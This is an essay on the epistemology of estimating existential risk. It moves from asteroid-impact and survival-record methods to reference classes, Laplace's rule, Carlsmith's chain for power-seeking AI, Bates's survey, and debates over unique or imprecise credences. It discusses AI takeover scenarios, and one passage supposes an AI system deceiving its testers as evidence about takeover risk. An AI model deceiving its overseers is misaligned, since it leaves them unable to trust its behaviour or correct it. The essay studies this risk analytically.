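Evidence can narrow an estimate if people have seen enough similar events, or if they understand how the event would happen well enough to calculate its probability. Asteroid impacts partly meet both conditions, which makes them the best case for an objective estimate of existential risk.

### Asteroid impacts

No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, so researchers can't estimate the risk by counting past cases. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes how they estimate it instead. Researchers use thousands of small impacts to work out how an impact's size relates to its frequency, then extend that relationship to sizes nobody has seen. They also use data from nuclear tests and some assumptions from physics to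 estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests.

Astronomers can also estimate how often impacts happen from the asteroids still in space, using a method explained in *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010). They simulate objects on orbits like those of real near-Earth asteroids, work out how often one such object would hit the Earth, and multiply by the number of real asteroids of a given size. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), three of five million simulated objects hit the Earth, which implies an annual probability of 4 in a billion for each object. The paper estimates that there are 22,800 real objects wider than 140 metres, based on an inference that surveys have found about 46% of them. Together, these figures imply one impact about every 11,000 years. With only three simulated hits,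 one more or one fewer would have changed the estimated rate by about a third. But the result is broadly similar to one that the astronomer Ernst Öpik published in 1958, when far fewer asteroids were known.

The counts of larger asteroids are also fairly secure. In *NEOMOD 3*, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024) combined more than 15,000 detections by a telescope survey in Arizona with infrared measurements of 428 objects, and estimated that 830 near-Earth objects, give or take 60, are wider than a kilometre. An analysis from 2011 had put the number at 981, give or take 19. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one probably left out some of the uncertainty, but the estimates differ by only about 15%.

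The size at which an asteroid would cause a global catastrophe is much less certain. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites estimates that an asteroid at least one kilometre wide hits the Earth every 500,000 years, and one at least five kilometres wide every 6 million years. The risk per century is therefore about 1 in 5,000 if one kilometre is enough for a global catastrophe, and 1 in 60,000 if it takes five. A passage in the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gives three kilometres as the best estimate of the threshold at the time.

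In *Sensitivity to Uncertainty in Asteroid Risk Assessment (Global Effects)*, NASA researchers Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues (2019) called the standard model of an impact's worldwide effects "completely based on assumptions". Those effects range from disrupted regional weather to extinction. When the researchers varied the assumptions, the assumed size of impact at which worldwide effects begin mattered most.

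Human behaviour adds more uncertainty. Governments might deflect the asteroid, or mistake the explosion of a smaller one for a nuclear attack and retaliate. *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* (Baum, 2018) finds that asteroid researchers recognise the human consequences as a major uncertainty but mostly study the physical ones.

Extending a trend from small events to large ones is riskier when people can't count the large ones, as astronomers can with asteroids. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal extended a trend from a data set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. The number of deaths per attack followed a clear pattern, which implied a 3 in a billion probability that terrorists would cause human extinction in the next 50 years. But titotal advises readers not to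 take this figure very seriously. The pattern held over three orders of magnitude, and reaching the whole human population meant extending it over seven more. A slight downward bend in the trend would make the probability at least a thousand times smaller, and new weapons could make it much larger.

### Humanity's survival so far

Another approach avoids listing hazards altogether. Humans have survived every natural hazard for at least 200,000 years, including any that nobody has thought of, so the total risk from nature can't be very high. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall turned this into numbers by supposing that the annual risk, μ, has stayed constant. The probability of surviving t years is then:

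P(survival) = e^(−μt)

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. At the first rate, the probability of surviving 200,000 years would be only about one in a million, and at the second, about one in ten. Counting the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000.

These bounds are based on how probable the survival record would be at a given level of risk. Working out how probable a level of risk is, given the record, also requires a prior. Almost any reasonable prior leads to the 1 in 14,000 bound, because a higher risk would give the record less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. The bounds based on a one-in-ten probability depend more on the prior.

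A more troubling objection is that nobody can observe their own species' extinction. If a species takes 200,000 years to develop science, its scientists will always find 200,000 years of survival behind them, even if nearly all species like theirs died out before reaching that point. They could therefore learn nothing from that record about the risk their species had faced.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the objection with several models of how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own past. In the simplest, a species has the same small chance of doing so every year. Suppose this would take a million years on average, but species typically go extinct after a thousand. The few that succeed must do so unusually early, typically after surviving only about a thousand years. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence that the risk was low. In this model, the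 correction raises the strictest bound from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000 at most.

The objection is much stronger if science can't develop early. At the extreme, if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, the record provides almost no information about the risk during that period. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because human groups developed at such different times. Artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

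They also looked at species whose extinction would not have prevented human scientists from existing. The highest estimate they cite for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is about 1 in 560,000 a year. That is well below the two bounds based on 200,000 years of survival, though somewhat above the 1 in 870,000 bound. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. These comparisons answer the objection better than the models do, because they don't require an assumption about how quickly science could have developed.

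The bounds cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Air travel has changed how new diseases spread, but the record still helps a little. Someone who thinks natural diseases now have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also think that modern conditions have made the risk at least 14 times worse. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, objects that deep history provides little evidence about whether modern civilisation would survive a natural disaster, because modern civilisation has existed for so little of it. The long record also can't put a bound on the risk from nuclear weapons or AI, because early humans had neither.

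### The reference class problem

The current year is one of about 300,000 in which humans have existed and one of 81 since people first built nuclear weapons. These two sets of years are different reference classes, meaning sets of past cases whose frequency someone uses to estimate the probability of a new case, and they lead to very different estimates.

John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century. Suppose that nine out of ten English people become less healthy if they live in Madeira, but nine out of ten people with tuberculosis become healthier there. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. The two statistics are consistent, but he can't tell from them whether he should go.

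The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis. If nobody has collected those statistics, Reichenbach thought the only option was to collect them. But narrowing the class eventually leaves too few cases. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of an insurer estimating how likely a customer, Alice, is to die within a year. Nobody else is exactly like Alice, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her and decide which differences matter.

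Alan Hájek distinguishes a metaphysical version of the problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is that Smith seems to have no single probability of benefiting, only a different one for each class he belongs to. Hájek thinks this stops being a puzzle once people accept that all probabilities are conditional. Smith has one probability of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and these don't conflict. The epistemological problem remains, because Smith still needs to know which probability he should rely on when deciding whether to go. Hájek argues that replacing frequencies with credences doesn't solve this problem either. A theory that lets people start with any credence they like may avoid it, but then it is unclear why those credences should guide anyone.

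Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. Suppose two hospital models fit all the known statistics equally well, but one gives each patient in a certain group a 30% probability of readmission and the other gives 10%. The hospital can count how many of those patients come back, and at least one model will need correcting. But they say the problem remains for a single case, and human extinction can happen at most once.

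### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a probability from a record of past trials, even if the event has never happened. Suppose that an event has the same unknown probability, p, in every trial, and that before seeing any trials a person treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n trials without the event, Bayes' theorem gives more weight to low values of p, because they made that record more probable. The probability of the event in the next trial is the average value of p under the new weights. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, this is:

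∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

If an event has not happened in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts its chance of happening in the next trial at 1 in n + 2. If each year counts as a trial, 300,000 years of human survival give an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 300,000, and the 81 years since 1945 give 1 in 83. For a technology that nobody has ever tried, n is zero and the estimate is 1 in 2.

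The estimate from the nuclear age is about 3,600 times higher than the one from all of human history, but hardly any of that increase has to do with nuclear weapons. Counting from the invention of the microwave oven, also in 1945, gives the same 1 in 83. The rule also ignores how close people came to disaster. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even, but the rule counts 1962 the same as any other year without extinction. Beard and colleagues describe a proposal by Gordon Woo, a catastrophe risk analyst, to use near misses as evidence about rare disasters. This is sensible, but it requires someone to judge how near each miss was.

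For an untried technology, the rule gives a 1 in 2 probability of extinction in the first trial, whether a trial lasts a day or a century. If each day counts as a trial, the probability that the technology causes extinction within its first year is 365/366, or more than 99%. With no past trials to learn from, the result depends entirely on the prior and the length chosen for a trial.

Other formulas give different estimates from the same record. Baum estimates annual risk as 1/(3n), where n is the number of years survived. For 200,000 years of survival, this gives about 1 in 600,000, compared with 1 in 200,000 under Laplace's rule. For the 77 years from 1945 to 2022, it gives 1 in 231, compared with Laplace's 1 in 79. Baum's formula is undefined for an untried technology, because n would be zero.

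Laplace saw the rule's main limitation, which is that it ignores knowledge of causes. After using it to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, he added that the probability is far higher for anyone who understands what causes the days and seasons. Similarly, someone who knows how a new technology works should usually ignore the rule's estimate of 1 in 2.

### Whether AI has a reference class

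Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction caused by AI has no usable reference class. They accept that the usefulness of reference classes is a matter of degree. Past tosses are an excellent guide to the next coin toss. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers an insurer uses for comparison, but that is good enough for insurance. Political events are harder to estimate, and they think extinction from AI is harder still. People have tried comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

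The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent 20 years studying forecasters, is more optimistic about using past cases to forecast unusual events. His example, which Narayanan and Kapoor quote, is the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. None of these classes fits perfectly, but using several makes it less likely that one poor choice will badly distort the forecast. Tetlock defends the same approach for the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

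This approach provides some information about AI. People have adopted a great many technologies without going extinct, which counts against very high estimates. But Nanda's example of gorillas suggests that sharing a planet with something more intelligent can be dangerous. The first class suggests a risk close to zero and the second a serious one. How much weight each deserves depends on whether advanced AI would be more like a tool or more like a rival species, which is much of what people disagree about. Rough classes are enough to show that a figure of 99.9% or one in a trillion needs a strong argument, but not to choose between 1% and 10%.

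Counting the deaths that AI has already caused wouldn't help much. titotal expects that extrapolating from such a count to extinction would give a very low probability, but the estimate would apply only to current systems, not the ones people worry about.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Good theories can sometimes replace past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a story in which Sherlock Holmes announces that he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect. Holmes has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and everything except the jewel's location is predictable. Nobody has a theory of AI development nearly as complete. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain, but this doesn't settle whether people could control such an AI.

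People instead split the event into steps and estimate each one. In a careful 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, for example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of six steps on the way to an existential catastrophe by 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. Beard and colleagues found that every source on AI in their review relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

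Alex Bates, a health economist, later adapted the chain in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and used it to survey 42 people interested in AI risk. Bates was asking about the risk from out-of-control AI once someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the survey left out the first step and added one to exclude cases where people deliberately give an AI system a catastrophic task.

| Step, given the ones before it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Average answer in Bates's survey |
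|---|---|---|
| People can build sufficiently advanced AI by 2070 | 65% | Assumed |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AI a catastrophic task | Not a step | 62.5% |
| Some systems encounter situations that lead them to do great damage | 65% | 85.1% |
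| The problem grows until humans permanently lose power | 40% | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% |
| All steps together | About 5% | 18.7% |

Carlsmith later raised the 5% to about 10%. Bates could find no published account of which steps had changed.

A chain like this makes disagreements easier to locate, though the numbers for the steps are still judgements. For example, the 14 people in Bates's survey who considered themselves at least marginal experts gave an overall figure of 29.6%. Nearly all of the difference from the whole group's figure came from one step, the probability that humans would permanently lose power, which they put at 76% and the whole group put at 57%.

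The choice of steps also changes the total. Excluding deliberate misuse makes sense for Bates's question, but someone estimating every kind of risk from AI would drop that step. If the other answers stayed the same, the product would rise from 18.7% to about 30%. People may also answer differently when asked the whole question at once. When Bates asked the same 42 people directly for the probability of catastrophe, their average answer was 23.2%.

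Long chains are especially likely to mislead when their steps depend on one another. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had about a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. As titotal points out, Silver probably overlooked that a candidate strong enough to survive one stage is more likely to survive the next. Trump's nomination alone doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but Silver later acknowledged that his reasoning was wrong.

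### How Bates gets 1.6%

Bates's main concern was that multiplying average answers hides how much people disagree. To show the disagreement, Bates used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed for estimating how many alien civilisations exist. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the answers together, and repeats this 5,000 times.

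High and low picks don't cancel out when the probabilities are multiplied. If four steps have a probability of 60% and a fifth has 10%, the product is about 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% can't raise it. As a result, about half of Bates's simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean Bates used to summarise the 5,000 results, which is the 5,000th root of their product, was 1.6%.

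Nearly all of the apparent reduction in risk from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from using the geometric mean, rather than from a better treatment of uncertainty. Because the computer picks each answer independently, the ordinary average of the simulations should still be about 18.7%. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 50% or 0.5%. The geometric mean is 5%, but their credence in catastrophe should be the ordinary average, about 25%, for the same reason that Lewis averaged the possible chances of a coin. Bates acknowledges that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, and cares more about the finding that a low-risk world is more likely than not.

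One problem with that finding is that each simulation combines answers from several people, which breaks any connection between the steps. Suppose half of a group gives 90% for each of two steps and the other half gives 10% for each. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% or 1%, which average 41%. Mixing the group's answers at random lowers the average to 25% and creates many simulations that match nobody's view. Bates acknowledges that the method works poorly when steps are connected. When Bates merged some steps to leave a chain of four, very low risks became less common, though the geometric mean hardly changed.

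Bates is still right that a single figure can hide how much plausible views of AI differ. A 19% risk could mean that they all put the danger near 19%, or that most put it close to zero and a few very high. In the second case, finding out which view is correct would be especially valuable.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these calculations assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that a very low estimate can be less reassuring than it looks, because the argument for it may contain a mistake. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then:

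P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. The estimate of extinction through terrorism shows how much the second term can matter. Suppose someone is 99% confident in extending the trend, which is generous, and would put the risk at 1 in 10,000 if the trend turned out to be useless. Their overall estimate should be:

(0.000000003 × 0.99) + (0.0001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000001

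The result is about 1 in a million, more than 300 times the 3 in a billion that the trend implies. Over 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. Cutting the 3 in a billion to zero would barely change the result, but doubling the 1 in 10,000 would double it. The 1 in 10,000 is invented, and the record of 13,000 attacks provides no evidence for it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, thinks uncertainty about the assessment itself is often the largest factor in estimating the risk of unlikely disasters, especially those involving new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that anyone who takes this seriously will end up guessing, because no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong. This is a little too strong, since the rate at which scientists find serious errors in published work gives some idea of how often arguments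 fail. It is much harder to estimate how large the risk would be if the argument did fail, because the argument was the best reason for any particular figure.

For a larger estimate such as Carlsmith's 5%, the correction can raise or lower the number. Suppose two people both accept 5% if the chain of steps is sound, and both think there is an even chance that it is. If it is unsound, the first would put the risk at 1%, because new technologies have not caused extinction before. The second would put it at 20%, because creating something more intelligent than humans seems inherently dangerous. The formula gives 3% for the first person and 12.5% for the second.

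## Whether the evidence fixes a single rational credence

Perhaps one of the two people who reached 3% and 12.5% from the same chain of steps reasoned badly. If a body of evidence supports exactly one credence in AI takeover, an estimate could be objective even if there is no objective chance for it to match, because everyone who reasoned correctly from that evidence would reach the same estimate.

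### What consistency requires

The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that degrees of belief have a logic of their own, and de Finetti soon reached a similar view. Both measured credences through bets. On this approach, a person has a credence of 30% in rain if they think $30 is a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if it rains.

Prices like these can be inconsistent. Suppose someone has a credence of 10% that AI systems will take over by 2050 and a credence of 80% that they won't. They would sell for $10 a ticket that pays $100 if there is a takeover, and for $80 a ticket that pays $100 if there isn't. A customer who buys both spends $90 and is certain to be owed $100. A set of bets that guarantees a loss, as this one does for the seller, is called a Dutch book. People are open to Dutch books if and only if their credences break the rules of probability.

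Someone who bets that the world will end cannot collect if they win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. Some philosophers avoid the problem by asking only what price a person considers fair for such a bet, whether or not anyone could collect.

The larger problem is that the rules leave the starting credences open, so someone with a 0.1% credence in takeover can be as safe from Dutch books as someone with a 60% credence. De Finetti required only that people obey the rules of probability and revise their credences by Bayes' theorem. In the encyclopedia's example, someone meets both requirements and is still certain that one of the encyclopedia's own sentences rules the universe.

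Ramsey thought credences should be more than consistent. In his example, a person judges every yellow toadstool to be unwholesome, and the best credence for that person to have in the judgment is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This standard works well for toadstools, but applying it to AI takeover would require a suitable class of past cases, and nobody has found one.

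### Equal shares for every possibility

Laplace held that, before any evidence comes in, possibilities should get equal probability if nothing favours one over another. John Maynard Keynes, who criticised this rule, later named it the principle of indifference. The principle works well for a prize behind one of three doors. For AI takeover, the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. The probability is 1/2 if they are takeover and no takeover, but 1/3 if they are that nobody builds advanced AI, that people build it and keep control, and that AI takes over.

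In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that miscounting isn't the only source of the trouble. A modern version of his paradox involves a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every length is equally likely, the probability that the next cube has sides shorter than half a foot is 1/2. Those are the cubes whose faces have an area of less than a quarter of a square foot, so if every area is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. They are also the cubes with a volume of less than an eighth of a cubic foot, so if every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8. Nobody has any reason to favour one length, area or volume over another, yet the three answers conflict.

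The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose that people will keep control only if at least two years pass between the first clearly dangerous system and one that could take over, and that they know only that this gap will last between one and ten years. If every length of gap is equally likely, the probability of takeover is 1/9, or 11%. But a gap of one to ten years also means that developers cover between a tenth and all of the distance between the two systems in a year. If every speed in that range is equally likely, the probability of takeover is 5/9, or 56%.

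Physicists have sometimes found out which possibilities to treat as equally probable, but they needed experiments. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. There are four arrangements if we track which particle is in which state, and the particles share a state in two of them. If all four are equally probable, the probability of sharing is 1/2. Photons behave as if there were only three equally probable arrangements, because swapping them makes no difference, so the probability is 2/3. Electrons never share a state. We have no comparable experiment for the possible futures of AI.

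### Maximum entropy

Objective Bayesians accept that probabilities are degrees of belief but think that a person's information determines the correct ones. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed choosing the probabilities that are as spread out as the known facts allow. He measured the spread by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. With no other information, entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, so the rule includes the principle of indifference as a special case. The rule can also use partial information. If someone knows only that a die's long-run average is 4.5, instead of a fair die's 3.5, maximum entropy gives a probability of about 35% for a six and 5% for a one.

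Nobody knows an average of this kind for AI takeover. Without one, maximum entropy again divides the probability equally, so the result depends on how a person describes the possibilities. The philosopher Jon Williamson replies that the choice of language already reflects some evidence. This may be true of terms that scientists have refined over centuries, but researchers still disagree about what would count as a takeover.

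Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, found a rule whose answer stays the same when the description changes, such as from length to volume. But it disagrees with Laplace's rule of succession: after 81 years without extinction, Jeffreys's rule gives a 1 in 164 probability of extinction in the next year, about half of Laplace's 1 in 83. For an untried technology, both rules give 1 in 2.

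People are still trying to find a method that always gives one correct answer. In *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence*, Fiorillo, Choi and Gómez-Ramírez (2025) propose writing down an exact model of what is possible and then giving equal weight to every indivisible possibility in it. Two people who use the same model will always agree. But if the model contains only a claim and its denial, any claim has a probability of 1/2, even the claim that the sun will rise tomorrow. Fiorillo and colleagues accept this result and say the model is at fault. The method would therefore give a number for AI takeover only after someone had decided which possible futures to count, and that decision would largely determine the number.

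### Logical and evidential probability

Keynes thought that evidence can partly imply a conclusion, much as premises fully imply one in ordinary logic. He did not think the strength of this relation always has a number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he held that no practical exercise of judgement could assign a number to every argument. Ramsey objected that he couldn't perceive these relations, and that people who said they perceived them disagreed about them.

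Carnap tried to calculate them. In his later system, suppose there are k kinds of outcome, and that s_j of the s cases so far have been of kind j. The probability that the next case is of kind j is:

(s_j + λ/k) / (s + λ)

The number λ determines how slowly a person learns from experience. When λ is small, the observed cases quickly outweigh the equal initial probabilities, and when it is large, the observed cases hardly matter. Suppose that ten earlier technologies resemble advanced AI and none escaped human control. If escape and continued control are the only two outcomes, the probability that AI escapes is about 1% if λ is 0.2, 8% if λ is 2, and 33% if λ is 20. Setting λ to 2 gives Laplace's rule, and Carnap's earlier system gave the same result in cases like this one. He later allowed any positive value of λ, and there is no logical reason to prefer one over another.

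The philosopher Timothy Williamson keeps the idea that evidence supports a claim to a definite degree, but gives up on calculating that degree. He starts with a probability distribution that measures the "intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses prior to investigation", then updates it on everything a person knows to get the evidential probability.

This is close to what Ord meant by his estimates, and it means an estimate of 1 in 10 can be correct or incorrect. But Williamson gives no procedure for finding the starting distribution and says people should resist demands for one. If he is right, AI takeover may have an evidential probability that nobody can identify. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, doubt that evidential probabilities exist.

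### Uniqueness and permissivism

None of these methods produces a convincing number for AI takeover, but a rationally required number might still exist. Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational credence in a claim. Permissivism is the view that it can allow several. Roger White's best-known argument for uniqueness, published in 2005, is about beliefs rather than credences. Applied to a juror who is considering whether Jones committed the murder, it runs roughly as follows:

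1. Suppose the evidence permits the juror to believe that Jones is guilty and equally permits the juror to believe that he is innocent.
2. If the juror knows this, studying the evidence is no better a guide to the truth than swallowing a pill that causes one of the two beliefs at random.
3. Nobody can rationally keep a belief that they think came about in such a way.
4. So the evidence cannot permit both beliefs.

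The third step is hard to dispute, but Miriam Schoenfield rejects the second. A juror has standards for weighing evidence, such as how far to trust an eyewitness, and thinks these standards usually lead to the truth. The pill might produce a belief that is probably false by those standards, so the juror has a good reason not to take it. White can ask why the juror should trust these standards when equally rational people use others. Schoenfield answers that nobody can assess standards without using some of their own.

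Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, argue that the usual motivations for uniqueness either rest on a misunderstanding of permissivism or assume what they are meant to prove. In a later paper, they imagine ten people who share the same evidence but reason about it differently. On every question nine of them reach the right answer and one doesn't, but which person is wrong varies. Each person is right 90% of the time, so any of them can trust their own reasoning even though an equally reliable person sometimes reaches the opposite conclusion. This is a good answer to White's comparison with a pill, but it relies on a track record, and nobody has a track record of being right about AI takeovers.

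Thomas Kelly accepts that one person may be unable to regard two opposite beliefs as equally open to them, but thinks two people could still rationally differ. As William James observed, people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and someone who cares more about avoiding errors will wait for stronger evidence before believing anything. This explains differences in belief better than differences in credence, because someone with a 10% credence in takeover hasn't committed to either outcome.

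Uniqueness is also much less plausible for small differences in credence than for large ones. It implies that if the evidence about an election supports a credence of exactly 70% that the incumbent will win, a person at 71% is irrational, however carefully they have thought about it. Most people would find that too strict. But if two people have the same evidence and one has a credence of 0.1% and the other 60%, most people may still suspect that one of them has made a mistake. A moderate permissivist can agree, because they think the evidence allows several credences but not every credence.

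The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, explains how people can take their own estimates seriously even though others start with different priors. A probability exists in someone's mind, because it reflects partial information. But a person estimating their chance of winning a lottery thinks about the tickets, not about their own mind, and can't improve that chance by wishing. Someone born with a 90% prior on winning would defend that figure just as sincerely. Yudkowsky still thinks that a single ticket out of a hundred million really does have a one in a hundred million probability of winning, and he sees nothing wrong with relying on his own judgement here, since nobody can rely on anything else.

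He is right about the lottery, where the number of tickets gives everyone a reason to prefer his answer. But the argument doesn't establish uniqueness. People who put the risk of AI takeover at 1% and at 10% could each dismiss the other in the same way, and there is no equivalent of the ticket count to give everyone a reason to prefer one estimate.

### Whether shared evidence brings people together

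Even if people can rationally start with different priors, the priors may stop mattering once enough evidence comes in. Suppose Ann's prior for AI takeover is 1 in 1,000 and Ben's is 1 in 5. They then learn something that is ten times as probable if a takeover is coming as it is if none is. Ann's odds go from 1:999 to 10:999, and Ben's go from 1:4 to 10:4. More evidence of the same strength, with each piece independent of the others, would have these effects:

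| Pieces of evidence | Ann's credence | Ben's credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 1 | 1% | 71% |
| 2 | 9% | 96% |
| 3 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 91% | 99.96% |
| 5 | 99% | 99.996% |

The first piece of evidence widens the gap between them from about 20 percentage points to about 70. After five pieces, they nearly agree.

Mathematicians have proved that something similar happens under very general conditions. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in 1962 that if two people learn from the same endless stream of evidence, their predictions about everything still to come will almost certainly become arbitrarily close. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a related theorem in 1982 for statements in a formal language. If the observations would eventually distinguish any two ways the world could be, a person's credence in a statement will almost certainly approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it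 is false.

Both people must agree about what has zero probability. If Ann is certain that a takeover is impossible, no evidence will change her mind, because multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero. Agreeing about which finite outcomes are possible is not enough. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair and another is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both think that any finite sequence of heads and tails is possible. But each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency the other expects, so they will keep predicting 50% and 60% however many tosses they watch.

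The theorems also concern an endless stream of evidence and don't show how soon people will agree. For any finite amount of evidence, some pair of priors will leave two people's credences far apart. And when a theorem implies that people will "almost certainly" agree, that certainty comes from their own priors, not from an independent guarantee.

These limits matter much more for AI takeover than for coins. Every coin toss gives the same kind of evidence, but AI systems keep changing, and each new one requires a new judgement about how it bears on the chance of takeover. A takeover, or the end of the century without one, would settle the question most clearly. Ann and Ben would then agree, but too late for their estimates to help anyone decide how to prevent a takeover this century.

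In the example, Ann and Ben agreed on the likelihood ratio, but they could disagree about that too. Suppose the evidence is that an AI system has deceived its testers. Ben thinks this is ten times as probable in a world heading for takeover as in one that isn't, because it suggests that developers can't reliably control what their systems aim for. Ann thinks that developers who look hard for deception are likely to find it early and fix it, so she thinks the discovery is half as probable in a world heading for takeover. Her credence falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, while Ben's still rises to 71%. Ben's odds were about 250 times hers before the discovery and are nearly 5,000 times hers afterwards.

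They could narrow this disagreement by finding out whether the deception survives retraining, or whether systems that pass the tests behave well elsewhere. But they would again have to judge how much more probable each result is if a takeover is coming than if it isn't. Evidence reliably brings people's estimates closer together only if they already roughly agree about what it is evidence for.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

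The evidence may not support a single number at all. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure with a probability, from uncertainty, which they can't, because the situation is too unlike others to be grouped with them. The second is now called "Knightian uncertainty". Keynes later wrote that for matters such as the price of copper in twenty years, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

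Joyce's proposal is less drastic. If the evidence is unspecific, a person should have a range of credences that includes every credence the evidence doesn't rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a person to a committee whose members each have an exact credence. The person thinks one outcome is more likely than another if all the members do, and suspends judgement if they disagree.

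A range of probabilities can express how much evidence there is as well as which outcome it favors. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and a second coin, which may be heavily biased, has never been tossed. A credence of 50% in heads seems reasonable for both, but there is far more evidence about the first. Joyce would keep 50% for the first coin and use the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second. Defenders of single numbers reply that the amount of evidence affects how far a credence moves when someone learns more. Under Laplace's rule, a head on the next toss would raise the probability of another from 50% to 50.5% for the first coin, and to 67% for the second.

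Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, agrees that ranges look natural for some questions. His example is a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems absurd to insist on an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste. But Elga argues that ranges lead to irrational choices. Suppose someone's credence in rain is a range from 10% to 80%, and they know that they are about to receive two offers, one after the other:

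- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%, and bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%. The range runs from well below 40% to well above 60%, so it seems the person could turn down either bet, or both. But taking both guarantees a profit of $5. A person who cares only about money and has a single credence, whatever its value, would accept at least one.

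Elga considers several ways to prevent the mistake. The person could bet as if their credence were 45%, the middle of the range, but then the range would set a price for each bet as exactly as a single credence would. Or turning down bet A could narrow the range, so the person would accept bet B. Elga objects that people would then have to change their minds about the weather without new evidence. For example, a person who put on a suede jacket would have to become more confident that it wouldn't rain.

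Two years later, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that his argument does not work against one rule, which is to choose the option whose worst expected result, across the whole range of probabilities, is best. Someone with a very wide range who follows this rule can foresee that if they accept bet A, they will also accept bet B and gain a sure $5, and that if they refuse A, they will also refuse B. So they accept both. However, the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning something relevant.

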